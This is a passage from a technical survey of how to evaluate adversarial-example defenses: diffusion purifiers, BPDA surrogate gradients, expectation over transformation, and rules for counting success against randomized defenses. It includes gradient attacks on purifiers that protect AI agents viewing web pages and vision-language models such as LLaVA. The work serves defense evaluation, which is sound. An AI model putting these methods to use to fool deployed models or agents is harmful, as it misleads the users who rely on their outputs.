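A good approximation can work almost as well as the exact gradient. Under the majority vote, Kassis and colleagues measured 43.75% accuracy when the attack used the surrogate and 39.45% when it used the exact gradient. They regard this difference as decisive, although it amounts to 11 of 256 images. Du and colleagues found a gap of about eight points in the same direction on 510 images. The exact gradient is probably better than the surrogate, but both improve on the adjoint method by much more. When Du and colleagues reran the adjoint attack on 100 images and averaged over 50 purifications,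 accuracy was 91.67%, barely below the 93.33% measured without an attack.

ImageNet results show the same pattern at 4/255. The DiffPure paper reported robust accuracies of 40.93% and 44.39% for two classifiers. Du and colleagues reduced these to 22% and 34% on 100 images. Kassis and colleagues obtained 29.69% for the second classifier under a majority vote of eight.

DiffPure therefore still improves on an undefended classifier, which would score close to zero, but the corrected figures, unlike the original one, do not put it ahead of adversarial training. In their 2022 study, Croce and colleagues cite an adversarially trained static model that has 66.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget and needs only one forward pass per image.

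Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect diffusion purification to fail. The denoising network's output depends on the submitted image, so following the gradient of the average loss changes the distribution of purified images until more of them fall into a wrong class. Kassis and colleagues use this to counter the defenders' argument that purified images always resemble natural images because the network follows the distribution of natural images. The theory shows that an attacker can influence the purifier, but only an attack can show that a small enough perturbation exists for a particular image.

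They then replaced the l-infinity budget with a limit on perceptual distance and used a chain of adjustable smoothing filters to spread changes over neighbouring pixels. This low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to between 0% and 3.13%, even under majority voting. Because the attack permits different perturbations, this result does not bound robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

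Newer defenses vary widely in the gradients used to test them. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the amount of noise to each image. An appendix describes an adaptive attack that treats the whole purifier as the identity, on the grounds that full gradients take too much time and memory. Du and colleagues found that this substitution can make an attack much weaker. PGD left DiffPure at 86.08% accuracy with the substitution and 41.76% with the exact gradient.

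*NADD* (2026) is easier to evaluate because its diffusion sampler has 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients. It uses the surrogate process for other purifiers whose full gradients are infeasible to compute. *TARO* (2026) reports that the low-frequency attack reduced both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the new defense remained substantially more robust. It also tests the new defense on adversarial images transferred from DiffPure. The defense's inventors ran these tests themselves, and DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for an independent evaluation.

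*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is the broadest application of exact gradients to recent purifiers. It tests the purifiers on web pages that an AI agent views as images. It uses checkpointing to compute gradients through every denoising step and needs an approximation only for JPEG compression. One of its two checks on the attack continued it to 180 iterations on 20 pages and added a restart with APGD. This lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points with one purifier and 15 points with another, so the original attack on the second purifier was far from converged.

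The other check raised the perturbation budget to 128/255 on ten pages. An attacker who controls the whole image can use that budget to turn it uniformly grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. With the same two purifiers, accuracy fell to 30% and 35%.

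## Approximating the backward pass

Some defenses contain operations whose exact derivative is missing or useless. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs the real defense on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a simpler function, the surrogate, on the backward pass. It also works on differentiable defenses, where it takes less memory and time than an unrolled gradient. If the surrogate is a poor approximation, the attack can fail and make a weak defense look robust.

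### The BPDA algorithm

Let $g$ be the defense, $f$ the classifier, and $h$ a differentiable function that responds to changes in the image roughly as $g$ does. Each PGD step then becomes:

```
forward:    v = g(x)                        (the real defense)
            L = loss(f(v), y)
backward:   q = gradient of L with respect to v
            q = transpose of J_h(x) times q (the surrogate's Jacobian)
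update:     x = project(x + α · sign(q))
```

The forward pass has to be exact so that the loss is that of the defended model and the classifier's gradient is evaluated at the image the classifier actually receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the surrogate in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and became many times less effective against another. If $h$ is the identity function, using it in both passes removes the defense from the computation, leaving a defense-oblivious attack.

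Since the surrogate's derivative is slightly wrong, each step is too, and BPDA usually needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

The simplest surrogate is the identity, $h(x)=x$. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the classifier's gradient passes back to the pixels unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used it against JPEG compression and against PixelDefend, a purifier that searches near the submitted image for one that a generative model considers more probable. The PixelDefend paper had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255 and dismissed attacks on the full defense, arguing that the unrolled gradient would vanish and take too much computation. Attacking with the identity surrogate reduced accuracy to 9%.

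The identity is not an option when the defense changes the format of its input. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Entry $k$ of $l$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$, and a tiny change in the value almost never alters any entry. Athalye and colleagues kept this encoding on the forward pass and used a ramp on the backward pass:

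$$h(x)_k=\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1).$$

The attack in the original evaluation left 50% accuracy at a perturbation size of about 8/255 on a model without adversarial training, while BPDA left 0%. On an adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

### When the identity is a good surrogate

A purifier can return almost the same image it received, so that $g(x)\approx x$, and still respond to changes in the input very differently from the identity. An attack depends on that response, so the usual argument for using the identity in the backward pass, that $g(x)\approx x$, is not enough to justify it.

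Rounding is a favourable case. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, but over a range of several levels its output rises by as much as its input. The identity has the right slope at that scale. Now imagine an ideal purifier that maps every perturbed image back to the original. Its output never differs from its input by more than $\epsilon$, yet the perturbation has no effect on it at all. For the identity to be a good surrogate, the purifier must pass on changes as small as the attacker's:

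$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx\delta .$$

An l-infinity attack can still work when the identity only roughly approximates the purifier's derivative, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. If a purifier halves every perturbation, using the identity doubles the computed gradient but leaves the step unchanged. Errors matter only when they change signs, which happens when the purifier reverses the effect of a pixel or mixes pixels together.

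The two-dimensional quadratic purifier from the previous section shows such a reversal. The identity approximation gives the gradient's second coordinate the wrong sign, so an $\ell_\infty$ step raises the score by $0.087\epsilon$ instead of $0.149\epsilon$. The score still rises because the first coordinate affects it more. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of the step, the identity approximation would put most of the perturbation into the second coordinate and lower the score by about $0.007\epsilon$.

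Croce and colleagues warn that the identity can become a weaker surrogate as the number of iterations grows. Small errors multiply across iterations. Suppose each purification step shrinks changes by 5% in one direction and enlarges them by 5% in another. The identity is nearly right after one step, but after 40 steps the factors are 0.13 and 7.0. The defended model then responds about 55 times as strongly in the second direction, while the identity gives both directions the same weight. Since these directions generally combine many pixels, changing their relative weights also changes the signs of individual pixel gradients. This fits the results for the energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps, where attacks using the exact gradient were far more effective than attacks using the identity.

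Whether the identity works as an approximation of the backward pass depends on how much the defense's steps together distort a small change to the image, so the number of steps is only a rough guide. PixelDefend works through an image pixel by pixel, which takes a very long computation, but an attack that used the identity still defeated it.

### Holding the controls fixed

The surrogate can replace just part of the defense. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) describes a defense that adds a correction, or control, to each layer's activations. The defense first fits a low-dimensional description of each layer's activations on clean images, using either principal component analysis or a small autoencoder. For each test image, the controls start at zero. The defense runs the network, measures how far the activations lie from their low-dimensional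 reconstructions, and adjusts all the controls by gradient descent to reduce that distance. After several rounds, it classifies the image with the final controls $u^*$.

Chen and colleagues reported that their controls raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 50% under PGD at 2/255, but they computed the attack on the undefended network. According to Croce and colleagues, Chen and colleagues considered an adaptive attack infeasible because it would have to steer the controls towards zero, and because the gradients of the optimisation were too difficult to calculate. An adaptive attack does not have to steer the controls towards zero, because the network can misclassify an image even when the controls are large.

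The second argument overlooks an easy approximation. The image affects the loss directly, through the layers, and indirectly, by changing the controls:

$$\nabla_x L=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}}_{u^*\ \text{held fixed}}+\Big(\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u^*}.$$

Croce and colleagues dropped the second term. Their attack ran the full optimisation to find $u^*$, then treated $u^*$ as a constant and backpropagated only through the final classification pass.

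No trained models were available, so the evaluators trained their own ResNet-20 and searched for settings that approximately reproduced the published results. Their version of the defense had 34.5% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD computed on the undefended network, compared with the published 50%. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when the 20 steps used the approximate gradient, and to 5.6% with 100 iterations of APGD.

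A simplified version of the defense suggests what the dropped term contains. For a linear network with no penalty on large controls, Chen and colleagues show that the best control for a single layer removes every part of the activations outside the low-dimensional space. The true Jacobian of the correction in this case is a projection onto that space. The attack uses the identity instead, so it uses some of its budget on changes that the defense will remove. The real defense ran for only five iterations and probably removed much less than the ideal one, which may be why the crude gradient worked. A better gradient might reduce the remaining 5.6%.

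A follow-up, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022), tests a similar method on adversarially trained networks and gives the attacker full access to the controls. The average gain under AutoAttack was between 0.5 and 1 percentage points, much smaller than the gain against an oblivious attacker. Even this may overstate the benefit, since AutoAttack was not designed for models that optimise at test time.

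### Averaging gradients along the purification path

In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) purify an image by making the classifier's predictions more consistent. In the version that did best on CIFAR-10, the auxiliary loss is the squared distance between the logits for two altered copies of the image, such as a flipped copy and a cropped one. The purifier takes five signed-gradient steps of size 4/255 to lower this loss. It repeats this with several limits on the total change and keeps the result with the lowest auxiliary loss.

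Unrolling this loop would not help an attacker. The sign function is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the purified image is $x+c(x)$, the correction $c$ also has zero derivative almost everywhere, so the exact Jacobian is the identity, except at pixels that the purifier clips to 0 or 1. The identity approximation therefore already matches the exact derivative, but neither includes the jumps. When a small change to the image flips one sign in a single purification step, the corresponding purified value can move by 8/255, the attacker's whole budget.

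Croce and colleagues dealt with this by changing the point at which they evaluated the classifier's gradient. Ordinary BPDA evaluates it at the final purified image only. They averaged it over the intermediate images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that the purifier produces:

$$q=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_{x_k}L\big(f(x_k),y\big).$$

Following this average pushes every image on the path towards misclassification. If a few signs flip and the purifier ends at a different image, that image is also more likely to be misclassified. The method still leaves out the purifier's Jacobian. It can help only when the classifier's gradient varies along the path, so it would change nothing in the quadratic example, where the score is linear and has the same gradient at every point.

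After 1,000 iterations of APGD, the attack reduced accuracy to 3.7% at 8/255. Shi and colleagues had reported 51.02% under a single-step attack computed on the classifier without purification. The comparison shows that almost none of the reported robustness was real, but it does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of running 1,000 iterations on the full defense.

Shi and colleagues had also tried an attacker who knows about the auxiliary loss. This attacker maximises

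$$L_{\text{cls}}(x)-\beta\,L_{\text{aux}}(x),$$

where the first term is the classification loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second. A positive $\beta$ favours images that already have a low auxiliary loss, so the purifier has little reason to change them. No value of $\beta$ gave the attacker an advantage, and they concluded that knowledge of the defense did not help in any straightforward way. But both terms refer to the image before purification. The attack never runs the purifier while it searches, so it cannot find an image that the purifier itself moves into the wrong class. It has the same blind spot as the argument that an attacker must drive the closed-loop controls to zero.

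### AID-Purifier on three datasets

AID-Purifier (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) changes an image to lower the output of a discriminator that detects perturbations. The discriminator takes activations from two layers of the classifier as input and is trained on mixtures of clean and PGD-perturbed images. At test time, the purifier takes ten signed steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its submitted value. As with the previous purifier, the exact Jacobian is the identity almost everywhere.

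Hwang and colleagues presented the method as an addition to adversarially trained classifiers. For one such classifier, they reported an increase from 51.64% to 52.65% on CIFAR-10, from 25.42% to 27.71% on CIFAR-100, and from 22.63% to 49.85% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They mostly used an oblivious attack, which computed the perturbations on the classifier alone. They also tried an adaptive attack, similar to the one above, that combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output, but it was no more effective than the oblivious attack.

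Croce and colleagues used the published classifiers and discriminators and attacked the full defense with APGD and BPDA. They attacked the static model with AutoAttack, and the transferred perturbations come from an attack on that model. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Model and attack | CIFAR-10, at 8/255 | CIFAR-100, at 8/255 | SVHN, at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
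| With AID-Purifier, transferred attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With AID-Purifier, direct attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

Under the transferred attack, the purifier appears to raise robust accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on CIFAR-100. Under the direct attack, it lowers robust accuracy by 5.5 and 5.1 points, respectively. BPDA's imperfect gradient does not weaken this conclusion, since a better surrogate could only lower the defended model's accuracy further. The static model's figures are also upper bounds, but AutoAttack is a strong test for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

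The defense did help on SVHN. A longer attack with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts reduced its robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, still more than twice the static model's 10.5%. The size of the benefit is less certain, because an imperfect surrogate would overstate the defense's robustness, and the drop under the longer attack suggests the first one had not converged. The static classifier was also unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can exceed 40% robust accuracy on SVHN without a purifier.

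### SmoothShift and mixed gradients

A defense often chains several operations, only one of which lacks a useful derivative. An attacker can replace the whole chain with the identity, which is easy, or approximate only that one operation and keep exact derivatives for the rest. A defense from 2026 shows why the choice matters.

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) defends large vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. It applies a randomly chosen smoothing filter to each image, then a random shift, rotation or change of scale. The second operation is meant to move the adversarial perturbation relative to the grid of square patches into which the model divides the image. For one model with patches 14 pixels wide, shifting an adversarial image by three pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 did not.

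The shift is cyclic, so pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, and the exact backward pass moves each gradient entry back to the pixel it came from. The identity leaves the entries where they are, and so assigns them to the wrong pixels. Consider a row of four pixels with classifier weights $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and a shift by one place. The defended score is

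$$x_4-x_1+x_2-x_3,$$

so the true gradient is $(-1,1,-1,1)$. The identity returns the original weights, with every sign wrong, and its step lowers the score by $4\epsilon$ instead of raising it by $4\epsilon$. Real gradients are less regular, but they do vary over short distances. Chen, Ouyang and Wu's own experiments show that a shift of three pixels ruins a finished perturbation, and an attacker who uses the identity misplaces every gradient by the same amount. A shifted image looks almost unchanged to a person, but its pixel values no longer match the original's, so the condition $g(x)\approx x$ fails.

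Most of SmoothShift needs no surrogate, because two of its three smoothing filters are differentiable and its rotations and changes of scale use ordinary interpolation. The third filter averages each pixel value with nearby values that differ from it by less than a threshold, so its output jumps when a neighbour's difference crosses that threshold. In their defense-aware test, Chen, Ouyang and Wu approximated the gradient of this neighbour selection and used exact gradients for everything else. They also averaged the loss over several random configurations, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

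Chen, Ouyang and Wu ran the test on 500 images from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Under an oblivious APGD attack at 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 10.92% without the defense and 42.42% with it. The mixed-gradient attack reduced the defended model's accuracy more than the oblivious attack did, and sampling more configurations generally reduced it further. At both budgets, 2/255 and 4/255, the defended model remained more accurate than the undefended one. They describe this as a partial circumvention.

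The remaining gain is again an upper bound on what the defense adds. The attack ran for at most five rounds of 100 updates per image, and the paper's tests on the undefended model show that APGD grows stronger with more iterations. The setting with the most samples per step, 20, also reused some attacks from an earlier set. In a separate test, perturbations optimised for one shift were most damaging when the defense used that shift and generally weaker at others, which supports the idea that unpredictability contributes something.

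For their comparison with rival defenses, Chen, Ouyang and Wu instead replaced each whole defense with the identity and averaged over 20 samples. This treats every method the same way, but it probably favours SmoothShift. The identity is a reasonable surrogate for defenses that quantise pixel values in place, but a poor one for defenses that move pixels around. A fairer comparison would use the best gradient available for each defense.

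### When a BPDA attack fails

A successful BPDA attack is conclusive whatever surrogate it used, because the attacker checks the final images on the real defense. But a failure can mean either that few adversarial examples exist or that the surrogate gave poor search directions, so Croce and colleagues recommend trying several approximations, including the identity and gradients from intermediate images.

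An evaluator can also test a surrogate directly by taking a single step along its gradient on many images and measuring the change in the real defended model's loss. If the loss rises no more than it does for random perturbations of the same size, the surrogate is useless at that step size. The steps should be large enough to cross the jumps in a defense that rounds or uses signs. For a differentiable loop, the evaluator can also shorten the loop until the exact gradient fits in memory, then compare its signs with those of the surrogate's gradient. Disagreement is enough to reject the surrogate, but agreement on the short loop does not guarantee agreement on the full one, because the errors multiply with each step.

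The attack on Defense-GAN shows how hard a partial success can be to interpret. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues attacked it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and first searched only among images that the generator could produce. They found adversarial examples there, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged and the classifier would then have misclassified. The real defense finds its replacement by an imperfect gradient descent, which altered those images enough to make the attack fail. Using BPDA on the real defense succeeded for only 45% of images. The attack failed on the other 55% because of errors in the defense's search, and a better surrogate might have broken more of them.

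## Attacking randomized defenses

When a defense makes random choices, attackers usually average the loss over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The resulting robust accuracy depends heavily on how many runs the attack averages, and also on how the evaluator counts an image that the model classifies correctly on one run and wrongly on another.

### The EOT gradient

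An EOT attack maximises the adaptive attacker's objective, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,L(F(x+\delta;\xi),y)$, where $\xi$ again stands for the random draws of the defended model $F$. The distribution of $\xi$ does not depend on the image, so the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates it by running the defense $m$ times with fresh draws:

$$\hat g_m=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(F(x+\delta;\xi_j),y\big).$$

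The attack has to draw new random transformations at every step. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defense that randomly rescales and pads each image. Its inventors had called an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible and had instead attacked a small fixed set. Their perturbations overfitted to that set, and the defense kept 32.8% accuracy. EOT with new draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

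The estimate $\hat g_m$ is correct on average, but its standard deviation shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$. An l-infinity attack uses just the sign of each entry. Suppose one pixel's gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 per draw, and the errors are roughly normal. The estimated sign is then right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below gives the pixel's average movement in the right direction, as a fraction of a full step.

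| Samples per step | Probability of the right sign | Average useful movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A pixel with half the mean gradient would need four times as many samples for the same reliability. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluations typically use about 10 to 30 samples, which can be too few. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a random defense with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples still lowered it by 6.34 points, so the attack had not converged.

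More samples reduce the noise in a gradient but not its systematic error. That error can be large, as it was in attacks on BaRT, a defense that applies a random series of image transformations. To attack it, BaRT's inventors trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' derivatives on the backward pass. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested this method on a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the attacks averaged over random draws. At 16/255, accuracy was 65.28% under the attack with imitation networks, 41.25% with the identity approximation and 26.06% with exact gradients. Each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not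 reproduce a crop that moves content across the image.

### When one sample per step is enough

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao et al., 2022) re-ran five published EOT attacks with one sample per step. The original attacks used between 10 and 1,000 samples per step and succeeded on every image. With one sample, they still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, though some attacks used more steps or a smaller step size. None needed more gradient computations than the original.

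The pixel in the table shows why this can work. If the gradient changes little over 100 small steps, each step has a 0.54 chance of moving the pixel the right way. After all 100, the chance that the pixel has moved the right way overall is about 0.8. A single step with 100 samples takes the same amount of computation and has a 0.84 chance. The steps must be small, or the noise will move the pixel from one edge of the budget to the other.

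Averaging gradients within each step helps more when the defense is noisier. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They tried to force a chosen wrong label with 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of 10 samples each, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one sample each. An evaluator with enough compute should vary the number of steps, the number of samples per step, and the step size.

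Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing is fundamentally flawed. The classifier must be accurate on randomly altered images, which usually requires training on them, but a classifier unaffected by the alterations also gets little protection from them. They illustrate this with points on a line, where each class follows a normal distribution centred on its label, $-1$ or $+1$, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move a point by 1, and the defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Of the points classified correctly before the attack, 59.4% stay correct without the defense, 70.4% with it, and 65.8% after the classifier adjusts to the noise. A majority vote over many draws returns the figure to 59.4%.

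These percentages leave out points that were already misclassified. Clean accuracy is 84.1% without the defense, 71.1% with it and 76.0% after the adjustment. Multiplying each figure by the corresponding percentage above gives 50% in every case, so by the usual definition the defense adds no robust accuracy. It misclassifies many of the fragile points before any attack. An experiment on CIFAR-10 in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* has the same problem. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a targeted attack succeeded on only 1.1% of images before the classifier was fine-tuned on noisy images and on 29.5% afterwards. But clean accuracy before fine-tuning was 14.7%, little better than guessing among ten classes, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.9%.

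### Averaging losses or logits

Standard EOT computes a loss for every draw and averages the losses. An attacker can instead average the logits $z^{(j)}$ from the draws and compute one loss:

$$\frac1m\sum_j L\big(z^{(j)},y\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\Big(\frac1m\sum_j z^{(j)},\,y\Big).$$

An attack can also average the probabilities across draws, as many defenses do to reach their final prediction. Averaging the cross-entropy loss instead can favor an image that fails to fool such a defense, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and one draw with a very high loss can outweigh the rest. Suppose the defense has two classes and uses three draws. One perturbed image gives the correct class probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.60, so the attack fails. Another gives it 0.4 on every draw, so the attack succeeds. But the average cross-entropy is 2.37 for the first image and 0.92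 for the second, so an attack that maximizes the average loss would choose the first.

Averaging the logits leads to the same mistake in this example, with losses of 1.20 and 0.92, but in practice it makes the gradient less noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the options on a random-transformation defense whose settings they had tuned for robustness. After 800 steps with 10 samples each, averaging cross-entropy losses left 71.70% accuracy and averaging probabilities left 65.06%. Averaging logits, and then maximising the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, left 58.26%. At 200 steps, increasing the samples from 5 to 20 raised accuracy under the standard method from 74.81% to 76.06%, while accuracy under the logit attack fell from 70.67% to 62.48%.

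Their full attack also applied the transformations in the same order to all samples within a step, gave more weight to gradients through the network's skip connections, and combined several momentum terms. Momentum averages gradients across steps, which also helps with noise. Together these changes reduced accuracy to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% for standard EOT. The difference on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, 29.91% against 33.83%.

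### Counting success

A randomized defense can classify the same adversarial image correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Let $p$ be the probability of an error on a single run. The table shows the chance that an evaluator counts the image as robust under each of four rules, for two values of $p$.

| The image counts as robust if the model is right on | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
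| A single draw | 80% | 40% |
| All ten draws (worst of ten) | 10.7% | 0.01% |
| At least six of ten draws (majority vote) | 96.7% | 16.6% |
| At least one of ten draws | over 99.99% | 99.4% |

The perturbation is identical in every row. The rule matters as much in real evaluations. DiffPure's accuracy under the corrected standard attack was 17.19% with the worst-of-ten rule and 39.45% with a majority vote.

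The right rule depends on how someone would use the model. The worst-of-ten rule suits a system that lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly. If each attempt has a $p=0.2$ chance of causing an error, ten attempts give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defenses should avoid randomness where possible when the attacker has full access, and report that removing it simplifies evaluation without weakening a defense that is truly robust. If the system itself averages many runs before answering, the evaluator should test that average. *Stochastic Security* treats the average of the logits over all draws as the real classifier and calls for attackers to use enough draws to approximate it before declaring success.

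Athalye and colleagues also tried the rule most generous to the defender, which counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong all ten times. The random rescaling defense still scored 0.0%. A low score under this rule is much stronger evidence against a defense than the same score under the worst-of-ten rule.

An evaluator can also apply worst of $n$ by accident. Many attacks check the prediction at every step and stop at the first error, but on a randomized model that error may come from one unlucky draw. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their Imagenette defense had 77.34% accuracy against AutoAttack with 10 EOT samples when any error during the attack counted. When they ran the finished images through the defense again with new draws, accuracy was 85.46%. Their own procedure avoids the problem by creating each adversarial image once and averaging accuracy over ten new runs.

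### Fixing the seed

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against the average model and then faces a single random draw. For diffusion purifiers, the EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the draw used at test time. An attacker who cannot predict that draw cannot compute its gradient, so the low correlation does not make EOT a bad attack.

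An evaluator can fix the seed of the random number generator so that the defense makes the same random choices during the attack and the test. The defense is then deterministic, and the attacker can use its gradient without EOT. If robust accuracy drops sharply, the earlier figure came mostly from randomness. If it stays high, something else is responsible, perhaps the purifier's optimisation or gradients that are misleading for another reason. The fixed-seed figure is not an upper bound for the random defense, because fixing the seed gives the attacker information that the threat model withholds.

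Croce and colleagues used this test on a purifier by Mao and colleagues (2021). The purifier takes 40 steps to lower a contrastive loss, which is low when a network gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image and different representations to other images. The randomness comes from the choice of alterations. Mao and colleagues reported 63.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using attacks computed on the static model. Croce and colleagues reduced this to 58.4% by using the identity approximation on the backward pass and 16 EOT samples. With a fixed seed and no EOT, accuracy was 56.4%. The static model's robust accuracy was 59.4%.

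Randomness accounts for about two points, some of which may only reflect noise in a gradient estimated from 16 samples. The optimisation has no measurable benefit, because the deterministic version scores below the static model. The reported gain has disappeared, although the random version's one-point deficit against the static model is only weak evidence that the purifier does harm.

The published code takes the "other images" from the batch under attack, so the attacker controls them as well, which could have favoured the attacker. Croce and colleagues also had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit one GPU. To test the effect of the attacker's control, they wrote a version that kept the other images separate and hidden. In that version, the purifier did not improve on the static model, even against attacks transferred from that model.

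### Hedge Defense

Hedge Defense (Wu et al., 2021) is random only in its starting point, which lies within 8/255 of the submitted image. From there, it takes 20 steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all classes. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a wrongly classified image has stronger gradients, so this process should undermine a wrong prediction more than a correct one. They reported gains of 2 to 4 points against attacks transferred from the static model. They also tried an adaptive attack, but it ignored the random start.

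Croce and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own implementation. To save computation, they attacked a 5-step copy of the defense, using the identity on the backward pass and 4 EOT samples. They then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defense. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with each static model named after the researchers who trained it.

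| Static model | Without the defense | Defended, attack from static model | Defended, attack from 5-step copy | Defended, worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The defense seems to add 2.9 to 9.1 points of accuracy against the transferred attack, but it changes accuracy by only $-2.0$, 0.0 and $+0.2$ points against the stronger of the two attacks on each image. Four samples is very few, and the copy is only an approximation, so a better attack might lower the defended accuracy further.

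### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defense that combines randomness with an unusual voting rule called CrossMax. The defense shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies and feeds them to the network together. Separate classifiers then make predictions from many of the network's layers, and CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is the third-highest of its resulting values.

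The defense needs no adversarial training, and its claimed robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks starting from a plain grey image also produced recognisable features of the target class, which the original paper presented as a sign of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two signs of gradient masking. The loss surface around an image was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. They also retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time.

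They trained models with the official code and built a stronger attack in stages. The figures are averages over ten runs on 100 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
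| Same, with more steps, up to 100 samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an APGD version | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The copy without CrossMax averages the layers' predictions. Using it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, and adding EOT lowered it by another 5.1. CrossMax was therefore a bigger obstacle than randomness at that stage, though the last round of changes included many more samples, whose contribution was not measured separately. In a separate test on 32 images, using more than 100 samples brought no consistent improvement. The copy also replaced CrossMax on the forward pass, which BPDA usually doesn't do, but it still worked better than attacking the real model directly.

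These results correct the first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, which reported accuracy close to zero. Fort traced that figure to a bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. In Fort's replication, the perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four. Over 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and rewrote the attack to save its final images, which a separate script then tested against the original defense.

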